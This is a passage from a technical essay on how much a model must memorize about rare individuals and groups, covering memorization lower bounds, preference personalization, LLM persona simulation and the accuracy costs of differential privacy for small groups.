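Brown and colleagues' theorem depends on many clusters having only one example, and they chose the number of clusters relative to the number of examples to make this happen. If the examples greatly outnumber the clusters, no cluster has just one, and the theorem has little force. The proofs also assume that subpopulations are independent, so nothing learned about one helps with another. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this is a big simplification for language or images, but they believe weaker results would hold without it, as long as examples mix useful with irrelevant information and the learner can't tell which is which.

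The observer in the definition knows the whole population and has unlimited computing power, so the theorem doesn't show that a real attacker could extract the stored details. To test a more realistic attacker, Brown and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on the 500 artificial examples. The attacker knew the name of a cluster with one training example, and could submit any list of features and see the probability the model assigned to that cluster. One attack went through the features in turn and kept whichever value made the cluster more probable. It recovered nearly every bit of the singletons from the logistic regression. A second attack, which tested each feature within many random lists and took a majority vote, recovered 97.7 percent of the bits from the neural network. Most of those bits were random and unrelated to the cluster.

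In one training run, the neural network stored details of the singletons before it could correctly label new examples from their clusters. After about 750 steps, it still mislabeled nearly all of those new examples, but the first attack could already recover almost 90 percent of the singletons' bits.

Attempts to recover training data can also fail. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) examines an attack that works backward from a trained network to its training data. Many different training sets fit the same network equally well, and some can be arbitrarily far from the real one. Without prior knowledge of what the data look like, the attacker cannot tell which set is real. In the forum case, a model might narrow the sixteen possible hospitals to eight. It would then hold one bit about the brother's operation, and no attacker could name the hospital from that bit alone.

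Successful extraction is good but not conclusive evidence of storage. A legal article, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), treats it as a symptom of what the model's weights encode. But Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen, and that the right prompt can make a model produce almost any text. Failed extraction is even weaker evidence that a text isn't stored, because a better attack may succeed later.

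Other definitions of memorization lead to different conclusions. For certain convex optimization problems (where any local minimum is also the best solution overall), earlier research found that an adversary could pick out most of an accurate learner's training examples from a larger pool. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) shows how to replace such a learner with one that doesn't memorize in this sense and has comparable generalization error, the gap between performance on training data and on new data. This doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues, because picking examples out of a pool is closer to membership inference than to data memorization.

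### Why accuracy requires so many bits

Brown and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle what happens when a few people share a view instead of one. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) answered this for three kinds of cluster in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. Their learner has a simpler task. It receives n examples from one cluster and must decide whether a new point comes from that cluster or from the background. The background has the same distribution as a random member of a random cluster, so nobody can tell a member from an outsider without knowing which cluster is in question.

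The proof follows information along a chain:

test point → training data → model

The arrows mean that the model has no connection to a future test point except through the training data. Suppose the test point belongs to the cluster. A model that held no information about it would accept members and outsiders equally often, and would be wrong half the time. To get the error rate down to α, the model must hold at least

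(1 − 2α) log₂((1 − α)/α)

bits of information about such a point. This comes to a third of a bit for an error rate of one in three, about 2.5 bits for 10 percent and about 6.5 bits for 1 percent.

To hold these few bits, a model must hold many more bits about its training data, because it learns about the test point only through that data. Under the ordinary data processing inequality, the model can't hold more information about the test point than it holds about the training data. Under a strong data processing inequality, it can hold at most a fraction s as much, where s is small if the test point and the training data are only weakly related. One bit about the test point therefore requires at least 1/s bits about the training data.

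Some of those bits describe the cluster itself, which is legitimate knowledge. A second inequality of the same kind limits this part to a fraction t of the total. Putting the steps together, and leaving out small error terms that some cases need, gives

data memorization ≥ ((1 − t)/s) × (1 − 2α) log₂((1 − α)/α)

In the Gaussian case, every feature is a number, and each member of the cluster is a very noisy copy of the cluster's center. Feldman and colleagues set the noise to about the highest level at which a learner can still succeed from one example. With d features, the correlation between two members is about 1/√d on each feature, and s is the square of that, 1/d. With 10,000 features, the correlation is about 0.01, and the model must hold about 10,000 bits about the training example for every bit it holds about the test point. Each feature reveals little, so the learner has to combine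 weak evidence from all of them.

More examples help because averaging them reduces the noise. With n examples, s rises to about n/d and the bound falls to about d/n. The result is much the same in the Boolean case, where each feature is a yes or no that leans slightly toward the cluster's typical value.

The third case uses Brown and colleagues' clusters, which have a few fixed features among many random ones, and memorization falls much faster. A fixed feature is the same in every example from a cluster, but a random feature has only a 50 percent chance of matching in two examples and a 25 percent chance in three. A handful of examples is therefore enough for the learner to identify and drop most of the random features.

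| Kind of cluster | Least data memorization, ignoring constants and logarithms | Range of n |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | d/n | The lower bound holds for any n; a known method matches it up to about √d |
| Boolean | d/n | Up to about √d; almost none is needed beyond about √d log d |
| Sparse Boolean | d/2^(2n) | Up to a small multiple of log d |

### Ten people instead of one

Suppose each person supplies one example with 10,000 features, and a group behaves like a Gaussian or Boolean cluster. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an accurate model trained on one member must store about 10,000 bits about that person beyond its information about the group. If ten members contribute, the total falls to about 1,000 bits for all ten. The Gaussian and Boolean bounds apply here because ten is well below their limit of √10,000, or 100, but the sparse bound covers only the first few examples at this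 size.

A simple method comes close to the lower figure. It averages the ten examples and keeps only the first 1,000 of the average's 10,000 features. These are enough because the average is much cleaner than a single example.

If a method meets the bound, the model holds at most about 100 bits per person on average. This is because Morris and colleagues prove that, for independent examples, the amounts a model holds about each one cannot add up to more than it holds about the whole dataset. So having ten contributors instead of one reduces the total tenfold and each person's average share about a hundredfold.

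These round numbers overstate the bound somewhat. A correlation of 0.04 between two members, instead of 0.01, is enough to bring the error rate from one example down to about 2 percent. At that correlation, the Gaussian formula with its constants included gives about 3,000 bits for one person and 300 for ten. Even 10,000 bits is a small amount for a modern model. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so 10,000 bits would fit in fewer than 3,000 parameters out of billions.

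Storing a hundred bits could still be harmful, since 33 well-chosen bits are enough to single out one person among everyone alive. The bound is also only the minimum that an accurate model must store. A training method that kept all ten examples in full would produce an equally accurate model that stored a hundred times as much. Training on more people makes it possible to store less about each, but the developer still has to choose a method that does so.

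### Many small groups

A real model has to learn many rare views at once, and Feldman and colleagues extended their bounds to mixtures of clusters, where each cluster's contribution to the total depends on how many examples it has. With k equally common clusters and about k log k examples, practically every cluster has several examples, so Brown and colleagues' theorem no longer gives a useful bound, but the newer one still does. For a million Gaussian clusters with about fourteen examples each and 10,000 features, it requires roughly 700 bits per cluster. Data memorization thus decreases gradually as more people hold a view, rather than disappearing once a second person holds it.

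When some subpopulations are more common than others, the argument also depends on how much accuracy a learner loses by getting a rare one wrong. Feldman's 2019 theorem incorrectly assigns the same loss, τ₁, to every missed singleton. *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (Assylbekov and Takhanov, 2026) showed that the true loss also depends on how often all the other subpopulations appear in the data. In the paper's smallest counterexample, with three subpopulations and three draws, the formula gives a loss of 0.3317, while the true loss is 0.3302. In a more extreme example with 32 draws, the formula overstates the loss by a factor of more than 1,200, but that example uses a rare kind of dataset and a list of frequencies chosen for that sample size.

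Most of the argument still holds after the correction. Every missed singleton still reduces accuracy, so the best learner still fits every example it has seen. Assylbekov and Takhanov also show that τ₁ is the correct average loss in accuracy per missed singleton. The formula therefore gives the right total for a learner that misses singletons at the same rate in every dataset, such as the one that guesses at random in the Zipf case and loses about 7 percentage points. It fails for learners whose mistakes fall mainly in datasets where singletons matter least. Brown and colleagues' result for equally common clusters and the bounds for a single cluster don't depend on the faulty step, but the extension to clusters of unequal size does and needs a new proof.

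### The twelve posts

A learner could infer a great deal about the rule from a second member's post. Suppose he describes his daughter's tonsil operation at another hospital in another month, with two elders again present. The elders and the spoken consent recur, but the brother, the hospital and the argument do not. The learner can now drop most of what was peculiar to the first post, as in the sparse case. If the community's outlook is a faint tendency in everything its members write, the Gaussian case is the better comparison, and a learner would need writing from many more members before it could drop each one's details.

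The woman's other eleven posts are a poor substitute for posts by other members. The bounds depend on the number of independent examples from the group, and twelve posts by one person are closer to a single example. Her brother, her town and her quarrel with the hospital may recur in all of them, just as the elders do, so a learner would have no basis for treating those details as incidental. Averaging her posts would make her own habits clearer along with the community's. A developer who wants to store less about her needs posts from other members, and collecting more of hers could lead the model to store more about her.

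The artificial tasks are also harder than the forum in one respect, because their learners start with no information about which features matter. The clusters are independent and all features look alike. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on thousands of accounts of operations and of religious rules by people outside the community. None of them mentions that this congregation requires two elders, but together they may provide evidence that such a rule rarely depends on the name of the hospital.

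## Can a model learn a rare view from people who do not share it?

Outsiders' writing can sometimes supply the answer itself. If the congregation belonged to a large denomination with the same rule about elders, a model could learn the rule from thousands of other members and would not need the hernia post. The lower bounds assume no such help exists. Feldman's bound is large only if a learner cannot guess the labels of singletons from the rest of the data, and Brown and colleagues assume that subpopulations are independent. These assumptions may be reasonable for birthdays or hospital names, but they are less plausible for values, because people who share one opinion often share others.

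### How predictability lowers the cost

Feldman also derived a version of the bound that takes guessing into account. For each singleton, let p be the probability of its most likely label given all the other examples. A learner that has not seen the label will be wrong at least 1 − p of the time. If the labels contain no mistakes and the learner keeps every memorization score at or below a limit γ, then

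expected error ≥ opt + τ₁ × E[sum of (1 − p − γ) over all singletons]

With ten equally likely answers, p is 0.1 and 1 − p is 0.9. If the rest of the data predicts the answer 90 percent of the time, 1 − p falls to 0.1. In the Zipf case, this shrinks the loss from guessing on every singleton from about 7 percentage points to about 0.8. A limit of γ = 0.5 still implies a loss of at least 0.4τ₁ per singleton when the ten answers are equally likely, but the bound implies no loss when guesses are right 90 percent of the time.

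These figures are averages, so they can hide errors concentrated in groups with unusual views. Suppose a dataset contains one example from each of a hundred small groups. Ninety groups give the answer that the rest of the data suggests, and ten give an answer that nobody would have guessed. A model that memorizes none of the examples is right about the ninety and wrong about the ten. The community of 300 would be among those ten. Models trained without the hernia post answer 95 percent of the time that a signature is enough. If a signature is enough in 95 percent of congregations, p is 0.95 and the post adds only 0.05τ₁ to the bound, even though a model that doesn't memorize the post will nearly always get this community wrong.

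### Two groups of 300

A perspective can be rare even though every part of it is common. Suppose one person in ten holds each of six opinions, such as that eating meat is wrong or that borders should be open, and that the opinions are independent. Then one person in a million holds all six. In a country of 300 million, that is 300 people, as many as in the congregation. A model could learn each opinion from the 30 million people who hold it, and could answer many questions as those 300 people would without reading anything they wrote. It could not do this for the congregation, because the rule about the two elders doesn't follow from anything other people believe.

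Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, built a system that works this way. It describes a person by six moral values (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity), each at one of seven levels, which allows 7⁶ = 117,649 different profiles. Even if no two people shared a profile, a survey of 10,000 people would include fewer than 9 percent of the possible profiles. The system doesn't need an example of each profile, because a language model scores every candidate response on each value and the system picks the response whose scores are closest to the requested profile.

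The test profiles were combinations of numbers, so the experiments do not show that a real person with a given profile would choose the same response. A member of the congregation could ask for the highest levels of authority and sanctity and get responses that respect religious leaders, but no setting of the six values specifies two elders or spoken consent.

### How many dimensions do people need?

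Some methods of personalizing chatbots assume that a few shared dimensions describe everyone's preferences. They start from a reward model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. In *LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), each user's reward is a weighted sum of K shared reward functions:

reward for user u = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K

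The method learns the functions R from everybody, and only the weights w are specific to each user. If K were eight and the assumption held, a model would need eight numbers to represent even a very unusual person, and it might estimate them from a few of that person's choices.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether personal weights help a model predict users' choices. They split each user's weights into a part common to the whole population and a personal deviation, then tested the model on choices it had not seen. They used PRISM, a collection of chatbot preferences from people in 75 countries, and Community Alignment, a similar collection from five countries. On Community Alignment, the common part predicted about 67 percent of choices correctly, three points better than the original reward model.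 Deleting all the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When the researchers fitted deviations for 60 new users from five choices each, accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and even 50 choices each gave no improvement over using only the common weights.

They also found an error in the software released with *LoRe*. The software stored the preferred responses as plain text and the rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. After the correction, accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, roughly the same as the original reward model's.

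This doesn't rule out individual preferences. Eldagla and colleagues warn that their method may miss weak preferences or ones that the model encodes differently. The method did recover preferences they had planted in the data. In the PRISM test, however, the planted preference divided users into two opposed groups, so that test gives little evidence about whether the method would detect a preference held by one user in a thousand.

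How much people appear to differ can also depend on which responses they are offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, describes a separate experiment with responses selected to be clearly traditional or secular, or to stress either survival or self-expression. Participants in all five countries differed substantially along both dimensions. But because the responses were selected to vary along these two dimensions, the experiment cannot show how much of people's values lies outside them.

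Other studies suggest that more than two dimensions are necessary. *Who Owns That?* (2026) needed 18 dimensions to account for 80 percent of the variance in 108 sets of human judgments about ownership, but only 14 for language models' judgments. *From Weights to Words* (2026) named 15 dimensions of preference between chatbot responses, and the largest, practicality, accounted for just 2.5 percent of the variance in choices. Some of the remaining variance may come from people choosing inconsistently, and some may come from values that the named dimensions leave out. The percentages don't show how much comes from each.

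A model can also match the largest group while missing a substantial minority. *Moral Machine* is an experiment that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributed 59 percent of the human comparisons to a pattern that protects the vulnerable and 26 percent to one that protects people of high status. The language model Gemma 4 31B matched only the first pattern. If a model can miss a pattern that accounts for a quarter of the comparisons, matching the main pattern is no evidence that it represents a group of 300.

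### Short written profiles

A written description can include things that a fixed list of dimensions leaves out. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a rater's past answers and write a short account of the values behind them. A second model used this profile to predict the rater's other answers. The researchers measured how much the profile improved predictions over having no information about the rater, then compared that improvement with the one from showing the second model the past answers themselves.

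On the four largest of their six datasets, the profiles kept more than 70 percent of what the model could learn from the past answers. This doesn't mean that profiles explain 70 percent of the differences between people. Demographic details such as age and religion usually helped much less, except on OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

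The researchers then replaced the individual profiles with a few shared ones and assigned each rater to the one that fit best. Two shared profiles kept 51 percent of the gain in OpinionQA and 60 percent in DICES, where 160 people judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic. With eight, predictions in both datasets were about as good as with a separate profile for each rater. Most raters in these datasets apparently fall into a few broad types, such as liberals and conservatives in OpinionQA.

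Shared profiles worked less well on the other two large datasets, but still kept at least 20 percent of the gain. One contains judgments of hate speech by 864 people. The other, ValuePrism, contains judgments from the standpoint of thousands of values, rights and duties, each of which the researchers treated as a rater. Sorensen and colleagues say these "resist categorization", but acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right groups. ValuePrism is only indirect evidence about people, because a person holds many values at once.

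The method chooses shared profiles in a way that works against rare perspectives. It starts from 100 randomly selected individual profiles and looks for the few that give the best predictions across all raters. A perspective held by one rater in a thousand has only about a 10 percent chance of being among the 100 candidates. If it is, the method will keep it only if it improves overall accuracy more than another profile of a common type would. A person whose perspective is missing gets the closest common profile.

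Individual profiles avoid that problem but depend on what a person's answers reveal. Several sets of values could explain the same answers, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that the model may choose among them arbitrarily. They also expect profiles to work worse for people whose values are hard to put into ordinary words, and they leave it to future research to find out who gets a poor profile. The member of the congregation might rate fifty statements about health care, none of them about consent before elders. Her profile would then accurately describe her as a religious person who trusts doctors, but it wouldn't help with the question about the signature.

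### Whom do the models predict badly?

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this question. The researchers collected 46 English datasets in which people rated texts, for instance for politeness or hate speech, and trained 15 algorithms to predict each rater's missing ratings. The algorithms came from six families, ranging from simple averages to neural networks that read the text. For each rater, the researchers calculated the share of texts the rater had not rated and a disagreement score, which is the average share of other raters who gave the same text a different rating. They then compared raters within the same dataset.

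| One standard deviation more of | Change in squared error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with other raters | +0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Texts left unrated | +0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

Squared error is measured here in units where 1 is the square of the whole rating scale, so on a scale from 0 to 100, an increase of 0.025 adds 250 to the squared error. If predictions for a typical rater were off by 20 points, predictions for a rater who dissents one standard deviation more would be off by about 25. Leaving texts unrated had no statistically significant effect. Neither result depended on any one family of algorithms.

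These results fit the idea that the algorithms predict people largely from one another. A few ratings may be enough to show that someone answers like many others, after which more ratings add little. But the study did not test whether extra ratings help dissenters, who might need them most. Raters who click at random will also often disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict their clicks, so the result mixes them with people who hold unusual views.

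Lowmanstone and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. They never removed a person's ratings to see whether predictions for that person got worse, and some unmeasured trait could affect both how many texts people rate and how they rate them. Their data suggest that a person could withhold ratings with little loss of accuracy, but only an experiment could confirm this.

### When a model fills in the rest

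A chatbot usually has much less information about a person than these algorithms do. It may have only a description such as "a conservative woman from Ohio" and must infer her opinions from data about other people. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four language models demographic descriptions of real survey respondents and asked them to answer as those people had. The surveys covered social attitudes in the United States and values in 63 countries. On the American questions, no model predicted individuals' answers better than a table of the most common answer for each demographic group. On the international questions, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple baseline.

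The models exaggerated how well identity predicts opinion. Political leaning explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. More capable models did no better. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to demographic prompts, and a model given more information about each person might do better.

Models can also make the opposite error and ignore the description. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that models expressed the same viewpoint on half of the questions tested, whatever profile they received. Both errors miss a dissenter's view, because the model gives either the answer typical of her group or the answer it gives everyone. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) also found that models given a persona tend towards its most stereotypical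 views and leave out minority ones.

This is a serious problem for rare combinations of common values. To answer for the 300 people who hold the six opinions, a model must not infer one opinion from another just because the two usually occur together. Real people often break such patterns. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) scored survey respondents on how far their answers to 46 policy questions departed from a consistent ideology. The median voter scored about 0.79, while language models averaged 0.60, close to strong partisans. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews similar findings, including one by Shi and Haupt that simulated philosophers' answers to different questions are too closely correlated. The model may have learned all six opinions accurately and still replace two of them with opinions that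 more often accompany the other four.

### Combining one example with what others know

A model can learn from other people and also memorize the rare person, and the two can work together. In the linear model of Zhou and colleagues, for example, a learner can recover some features it has seen only once. Most training examples in that model contain at most one rare feature. The learner works out the effects of the common features from examples with no rare features. It can then subtract those effects from the single example with the rare feature, and the remainder must be due to that feature.

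A model would learn about the hospital, the worried relatives and perhaps the argument with the surgeon from thousands of other accounts of surgery, leaving only the elders and the spoken consent to learn from the hernia post. This subtraction fails if the post contains two things found nowhere else, such as the elders and a ban on operations during a fast, because one example shows only their combined effect. The learner in the linear model finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so it would split that effect equally between them.

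The experiment with sums of images shows that a little memorization can make a large difference. For the network that added up its results for the three images, the penalty on large weights raised the training loss only from 0.0004 to 0.02, but it raised the test loss on pairs of rare characters from 0.18 to 2.87. The network that mixed the images from the start had a test loss of about 23 with or without the penalty, so memorizing the characters did not help it.

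A chatbot that has memorized the rule about elders from one post might similarly combine it with common knowledge about vaccination, and infer that a member would want two elders present for an injection. Skill at combining facts would not help a model that had never learned the rule. The inference could still be wrong, because the community may not think an injection needs consent before elders. Zhou and colleagues also note that memorization can hurt when a rare feature is mislabeled or coincides with something irrelevant.

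Learning from outsiders can work for the 300 people who combine six common opinions, as long as the model doesn't replace their opinions with more typical ones. It can also work for a group that reaches an unusual conclusion from widely shared premises, if the model can follow the same reasoning. But it distorts the views of people who resemble a large group in most ways and differ from it in one. The members of the congregation may answer questions about taxes, schools and marriage much like other religious conservatives. The more accurately a model predicts those answers, the more reason its developer has to trust it when it wrongly predicts that they consider a signature enough.

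## What does differential privacy cost small groups?

Nothing that outsiders write will tell a model about the two elders, so it has to learn the rule from the hernia post, and differential privacy limits how much it can learn from any one post. Feldman turned this limit into a ceiling on accuracy. Let p again be the probability of a singleton's most likely label, given all the other examples. Averaged over the labels it might have, a model trained with DP gets the singleton right with a probability of at most

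exp(ε) × p + δ

With ten equally likely answers, p is 0.1, so the ceiling is about 11 percent at ε = 0.1 and 27 percent at ε = 1. Above ε = 2.3, it exceeds 100 percent and imposes no limit. If the rest of the data predicts the answer 90 percent of the time, the ceiling passes 100 percent at an ε of about 0.11. The ceiling applies even to a weaker form of DP that protects only an example's label.

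In theory, strict privacy makes a model much less accurate for people whose answers can't be predicted from anyone else's data, and barely affects its accuracy for everyone else. Results from experiments on real groups are more mixed, partly because developers use a wide range of privacy budgets and partly because the training method can reduce accuracy more than the privacy guarantee requires.

### How DP-SGD treats an unusual example

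Developers usually train differentially private neural networks with DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. At each step, SGD draws a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one. An example's gradient is a list of numbers showing how to adjust every parameter to reduce the model's error on that example. SGD then averages the gradients and adjusts the model slightly.

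DP-SGD adds two steps. Before combining the gradients, it limits the length of each one to a cap C. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, write the rule as

clipped gradient = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient g. If the cap is 1, a typical gradient of length 0.8 passes through unchanged. A rare example's gradient of length 4 keeps its direction, but DP-SGD cuts it to a quarter of its length. DP-SGD then adds random noise to every number in the combined gradient and uses the result to update the model.

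Rare examples tend to have long gradients because the model still gets them wrong after learning the common patterns, so clipping tends to shorten them more. The noise also affects them more. Suppose 500 examples in a batch share a pattern, and their gradients of length 0.8 all point the same way. Together they push the model 400 units in that direction. A rare example, clipped to length 1, pushes it one unit in a different direction. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in every direction, it barely changes the 400-unit push but is usually larger than the one-unit push.

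Raising the cap from 1 to 4 would preserve the rare gradient's full size of 4. But the noise has to grow in proportion to the cap to give the same privacy guarantee, so its standard deviation would rise from 2 to 8. The gradient would still be half the noise's standard deviation, as it was with the lower cap.

A rough calculation shows how this adds up over a whole training run. With N training examples and batches of B, each example turns up in about a fraction B/N of the T steps, so it can push the model by at most C × T × B/N in total. If the noise at each step has a standard deviation of σ × C, independent noise over T steps accumulates to σ × C × √T. The ratio of the push to the noise is then at most

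B√T / (σN)

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) gives the same expression as an approximation of ε, the privacy budget. Ignoring constants, ε is therefore the most that one example can stand out from the noise over the whole of training. Ten examples that all push the model in the same direction can stand out ten times as much, so the number of people who share a view matters a lot under DP.

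### Why some groups pay more

Feldman calculated the accuracy loss for a large group with 50,000 examples and a small one with 10,000. Each group contains 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies. There are ten equally likely labels, and the subpopulations' labels are independent of one another. No example's memorization score may exceed one half. In this setting, that limit reduces accuracy as much as label privacy at ε = ln 6, or about 1.8, because under either limit the learner can get a singleton right at most 60 percent of the time.

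| Group | Training examples | Subpopulations | Lowest possible error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Small | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.113 | 0.035 |
| Large but more varied | 50,000 | 25,000 | 0.107 | 0.031 |

The limit raises error more than twice as much for the small group as for the large one. Averaged over everyone in those two groups, the extra error is only about 0.018, so a developer who looked at overall accuracy would see a loss of less than two percentage points. The third row shows a separate group with as many examples as the large one but five times as many subpopulations. Its error rises about twice as much as the large group's. The increase depends on the number of examples per subpopulation, so a big group with many different ways of life can also lose more accuracy.

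These figures still hold after Assylbekov and Takhanov's correction to Feldman's theorem, because under the limit the learner must miss each singleton at least 40 percent of the time in every dataset.

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, prove that a differentially private learner can have a low overall error rate and still be wrong more than half the time about a minority. Their data contain a few common subpopulations and a minority made up of a very large number of rare ones. They measure unfairness by the accuracy gap, which is the error rate on the minority minus the overall error rate. Their first theorem covers any learner with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that makes no mistakes on subpopulations appearing more than once in its data. For some distributions of data and labels, such a learner has an overall error below 2.5 percent but an accuracy gap of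 at least 0.5. Such a minority can make up at most 5 percent of the data, since errors on a larger one would push the overall error above 2.5 percent.

The theorem shows that such distributions exist, but not that they are common. It also doesn't separate the harm done by privacy from the harm done by scarce data. Some rare subpopulations never appear in the training set, and a learner without privacy would get those wrong too.

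An example from the same paper separates the error due to privacy from the error due to scarce data. A simple private learner flips each training label with a probability of 47.5 percent, which gives ε = 0.1, and then takes a majority vote within each subpopulation. There are two possible labels and 100,000 training examples. Eight common subpopulations supply 80 percent of the examples, and 100,000 rare ones supply the rest. The common subpopulations have about 10,000 examples each, so they almost always get the right label despite the flipping. The error rate on the rare ones is about 49.5 percent, barely better than chance. Without flipping it would still be about 41 percent, because most of the rare subpopulations have no training examples. Privacy therefore removes nearly all of the learner's already small advantage over guessing on the rare subpopulations.

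Assuming that the learner makes no mistakes on subpopulations seen twice is also an idealization. If someone changed both labels of such a subpopulation, the model's answer would have to change with certainty, and DP at these settings doesn't let two examples have that much effect. A second theorem by Sanyal and colleagues allows mistakes on common subpopulations and gives a lower bound on the gap that rises as ε shrinks or as rare subpopulations grow more numerous relative to the data.

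They also prove a kind of converse, that a developer can make a model fairer by giving up overall accuracy. If the privacy budget is strict enough, the learner starts to fail on the majority as well, and the gap closes. In their experiment with synthetic data, the strictest budgets gave an overall accuracy of about 60 percent and a small gap. As the budget loosened, the gap widened while the model became more accurate for the majority, then narrowed as the model learned about the minority. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a private model serves a minority well, unless its accuracy for that minority is also known.

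Group size only partly determines how much accuracy a group loses under private training. Sanyal and colleagues trained networks to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces labeled with attributes such as hair color. When they used eleven attributes to divide the faces into small groups, private training widened the accuracy gap for the smallest groups. The gap did not widen when they used eleven other attributes, which produced groups of similar sizes. They leave the reason open. One possibility is that only some attributes change which facial features distinguish men from women. If a small group is defined by attributes that don't, a network could learn to classify its members from everyone else's photographs.

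### Evidence from trained networks

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov gave the first experimental evidence that differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. They used DP-SGD to train networks that classified faces by gender and age and tweets by sentiment. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2019 paper attributed the disparity mainly to imbalance between groups, because underrepresented groups produce larger gradients, which clipping shrinks more. Researchers later found the effect even with slight imbalances and loose privacy budgets. An overrepresented group could also lose more accuracy than others if its gradients were larger on average, as they may be when its data are more complex.

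Two theoretical papers from 2026 trace how this happens inside a small network. Xu and Chen analyzed networks with two layers that learn to recognize a common and a rare pattern in each of two classes. For a group of examples that share a pattern, the part of the test loss due to privacy is at most a constant times

m / (Λ × γ × F)

Here m is the number of neurons per class, and γ is the group's share of the training data. Λ reflects how much of the group's gradients remains after clipping, and F is the strength of the group's pattern divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. All else equal, a group with a tenth of another's share of the data has an upper bound ten times as high. Halving the strength of a group's pattern raises the bound at least about as much as halving its share, leaving aside the effect of pattern strength on clipping. Xu and Chen's lower bound on the expected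 loss also grows as γ or F shrinks, so these effects are not just artifacts of a loose upper bound.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) study memorization more directly in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*. In their model, each example has a signal common to its class and detail that varies from one example to the next. They measure memorization by how closely a neuron's weights align with that detail. This alignment grows during training, but clipping slows it and noise disrupts it. They prove that a network trained with DP-SGD has a much higher error on long-tailed examples than on the data as a whole. They define long-tailed examples as those whose detail closely matches what an ordinary network has memorized, so the result fits Feldman's argument that private models fail where other models succeed by memorizing.

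Both analyses assume a very simple network and patterns that don't overlap, so their setting is very different from a language model learning about religious rules. Xu and Chen also cite other researchers' work showing that privacy noise can improve the accuracy of two-layer networks on very high-dimensional data, so even in this simple setting the harm depends on conditions.

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, July 2026) found much larger losses in real data, though not where one might expect. The study compared ordinary neural networks with networks trained by DP-SGD at ε = 8. It divided each dataset into four subgroups by whether a person belonged to a privileged group and whether the correct label was the favorable outcome. The privileged group was people aged 25 or over in Bank (marketing records), and white people in COMPAS (criminal records)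 and MEPS (a survey of medical spending). The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each subgroup gained or lost under DP-SGD, without any method for improving fairness.

| Dataset | Unprivileged, unfavorable | Privileged, unfavorable | Unprivileged, favorable | Privileged, favorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | +12.9 | +4.0 | −48.7 | −43.6 |
| COMPAS | −2.9 | +8.6 | −7.6 | −26.3 |
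| MEPS | +2.3 | +9.5 | −27.1 | −48.8 |

Accuracy fell below 5 percent for the privileged favorable subgroup in COMPAS and both favorable subgroups in MEPS. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, showed a similar pattern when trained with DP. In one set of runs, both favorable subgroups in all three datasets lost 25 to 40 points.

In Suleymanov and colleagues' results, the people who lost the most accuracy were those whose correct label was the favorable one, whether or not they were privileged. In COMPAS and MEPS, the privileged among them lost more. In most cases accuracy rose for people whose correct label was unfavorable and fell for those whose correct label was favorable, which means that the private networks gave the unfavorable answer more often to nearly everybody. This is a serious failure, and something similar might happen to the congregation, since a model that falls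 back on one answer for everybody will say that a signature is enough. Suleymanov and colleagues conclude that the loss often falls on underrepresented groups, but their results are not evidence that DP singles out social minorities.

The same audit shows why a change in accuracy can be a poor guide. On law school admissions data, DP-SGD made no difference to any subgroup, because the network trained without DP already misclassified almost everyone with the unfavorable label. Suleymanov and colleagues also found that some fairness scores improved under DP only because the groups that had been doing well did worse, much as Sanyal and colleagues' converse would suggest.

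### Private training without wider gaps

Berrada and colleagues dispute that private training must widen the gaps between groups. They took a network already trained on ImageNet-21K, a public collection of 14 million photographs, and used DP-SGD to fine-tune it, or train it further, on two smaller sets of chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with a condition higher than a random patient without it.

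| X-ray dataset | Images | AUC without DP | AUC at ε = 8 | AUC at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
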